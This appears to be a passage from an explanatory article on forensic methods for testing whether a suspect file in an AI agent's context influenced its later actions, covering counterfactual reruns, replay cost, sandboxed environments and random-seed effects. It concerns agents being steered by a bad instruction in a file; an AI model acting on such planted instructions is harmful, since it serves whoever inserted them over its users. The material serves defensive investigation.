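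For a file that nobody planted, the most direct test is to run the session again without it. The researcher restores the project to its state before step 30, replaces the file with neutral text and lets the agent continue. A write that changes or disappears is evidence of influence. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an exact reconstruction must recompute every step from the one where the input arrived, which is *T* − *τ* + 1 steps for an input at step *τ* of *T*. For the bad file, that is 200 − 30 + 1 = 171 steps, the same number that the single-node graph marks.

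Replacing the file in the prompt for a single later request takes less computation, but it can miss indirect effects. By step 35, the agent may have restated the bad instruction in its own words, and that restatement would still be in the prompt. The provider test showed how much influence can remain after someone removes only the original message.

The rerun also needs a safe copy of the environment. Commands should run against the restored files, and emails or payments should go to a simulation. The user's replies are harder to reproduce, because the user might have said something different if the agent had behaved differently.

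The model's randomness makes the results harder to interpret. A write may change in the rerun even though the file had no effect on it, or stay the same even though the file did affect it. In the provider test, agents that had never received the preference still avoided the provider 32% of the time. If a write had the same 32% chance of appearing without the bad file, a single rerun could reproduce it and lead the researcher to conclude that the file didn't matter. Five independent reruns would all reproduce it only about 0.3% of the time.

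The researcher also needs to rerun the agent several times with the original file, to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. They can then compare how often each write appears with and without the file. It is better to match the runs by which files changed and how than by step number, since an agent might make the same edit at step 35 in one run and step 42 in another.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, helps only in some cases. With matched seeds, Yao and colleagues got identical text in all 450 comparisons between their selective replay and a full restart. But both of those runs lacked the unwanted information, so their prompts could stay the same. A test of influence compares a run that has the suspect file with one that doesn't, so the prompts differ. That difference may change the model's probabilities, and the same seed can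 then produce different choices for reasons that have little to do with the file's meaning. Some providers also don't let users set a seed. Wang, Yu and colleagues could set one for two of their three models, but not for Gemini-3.6-Flash.
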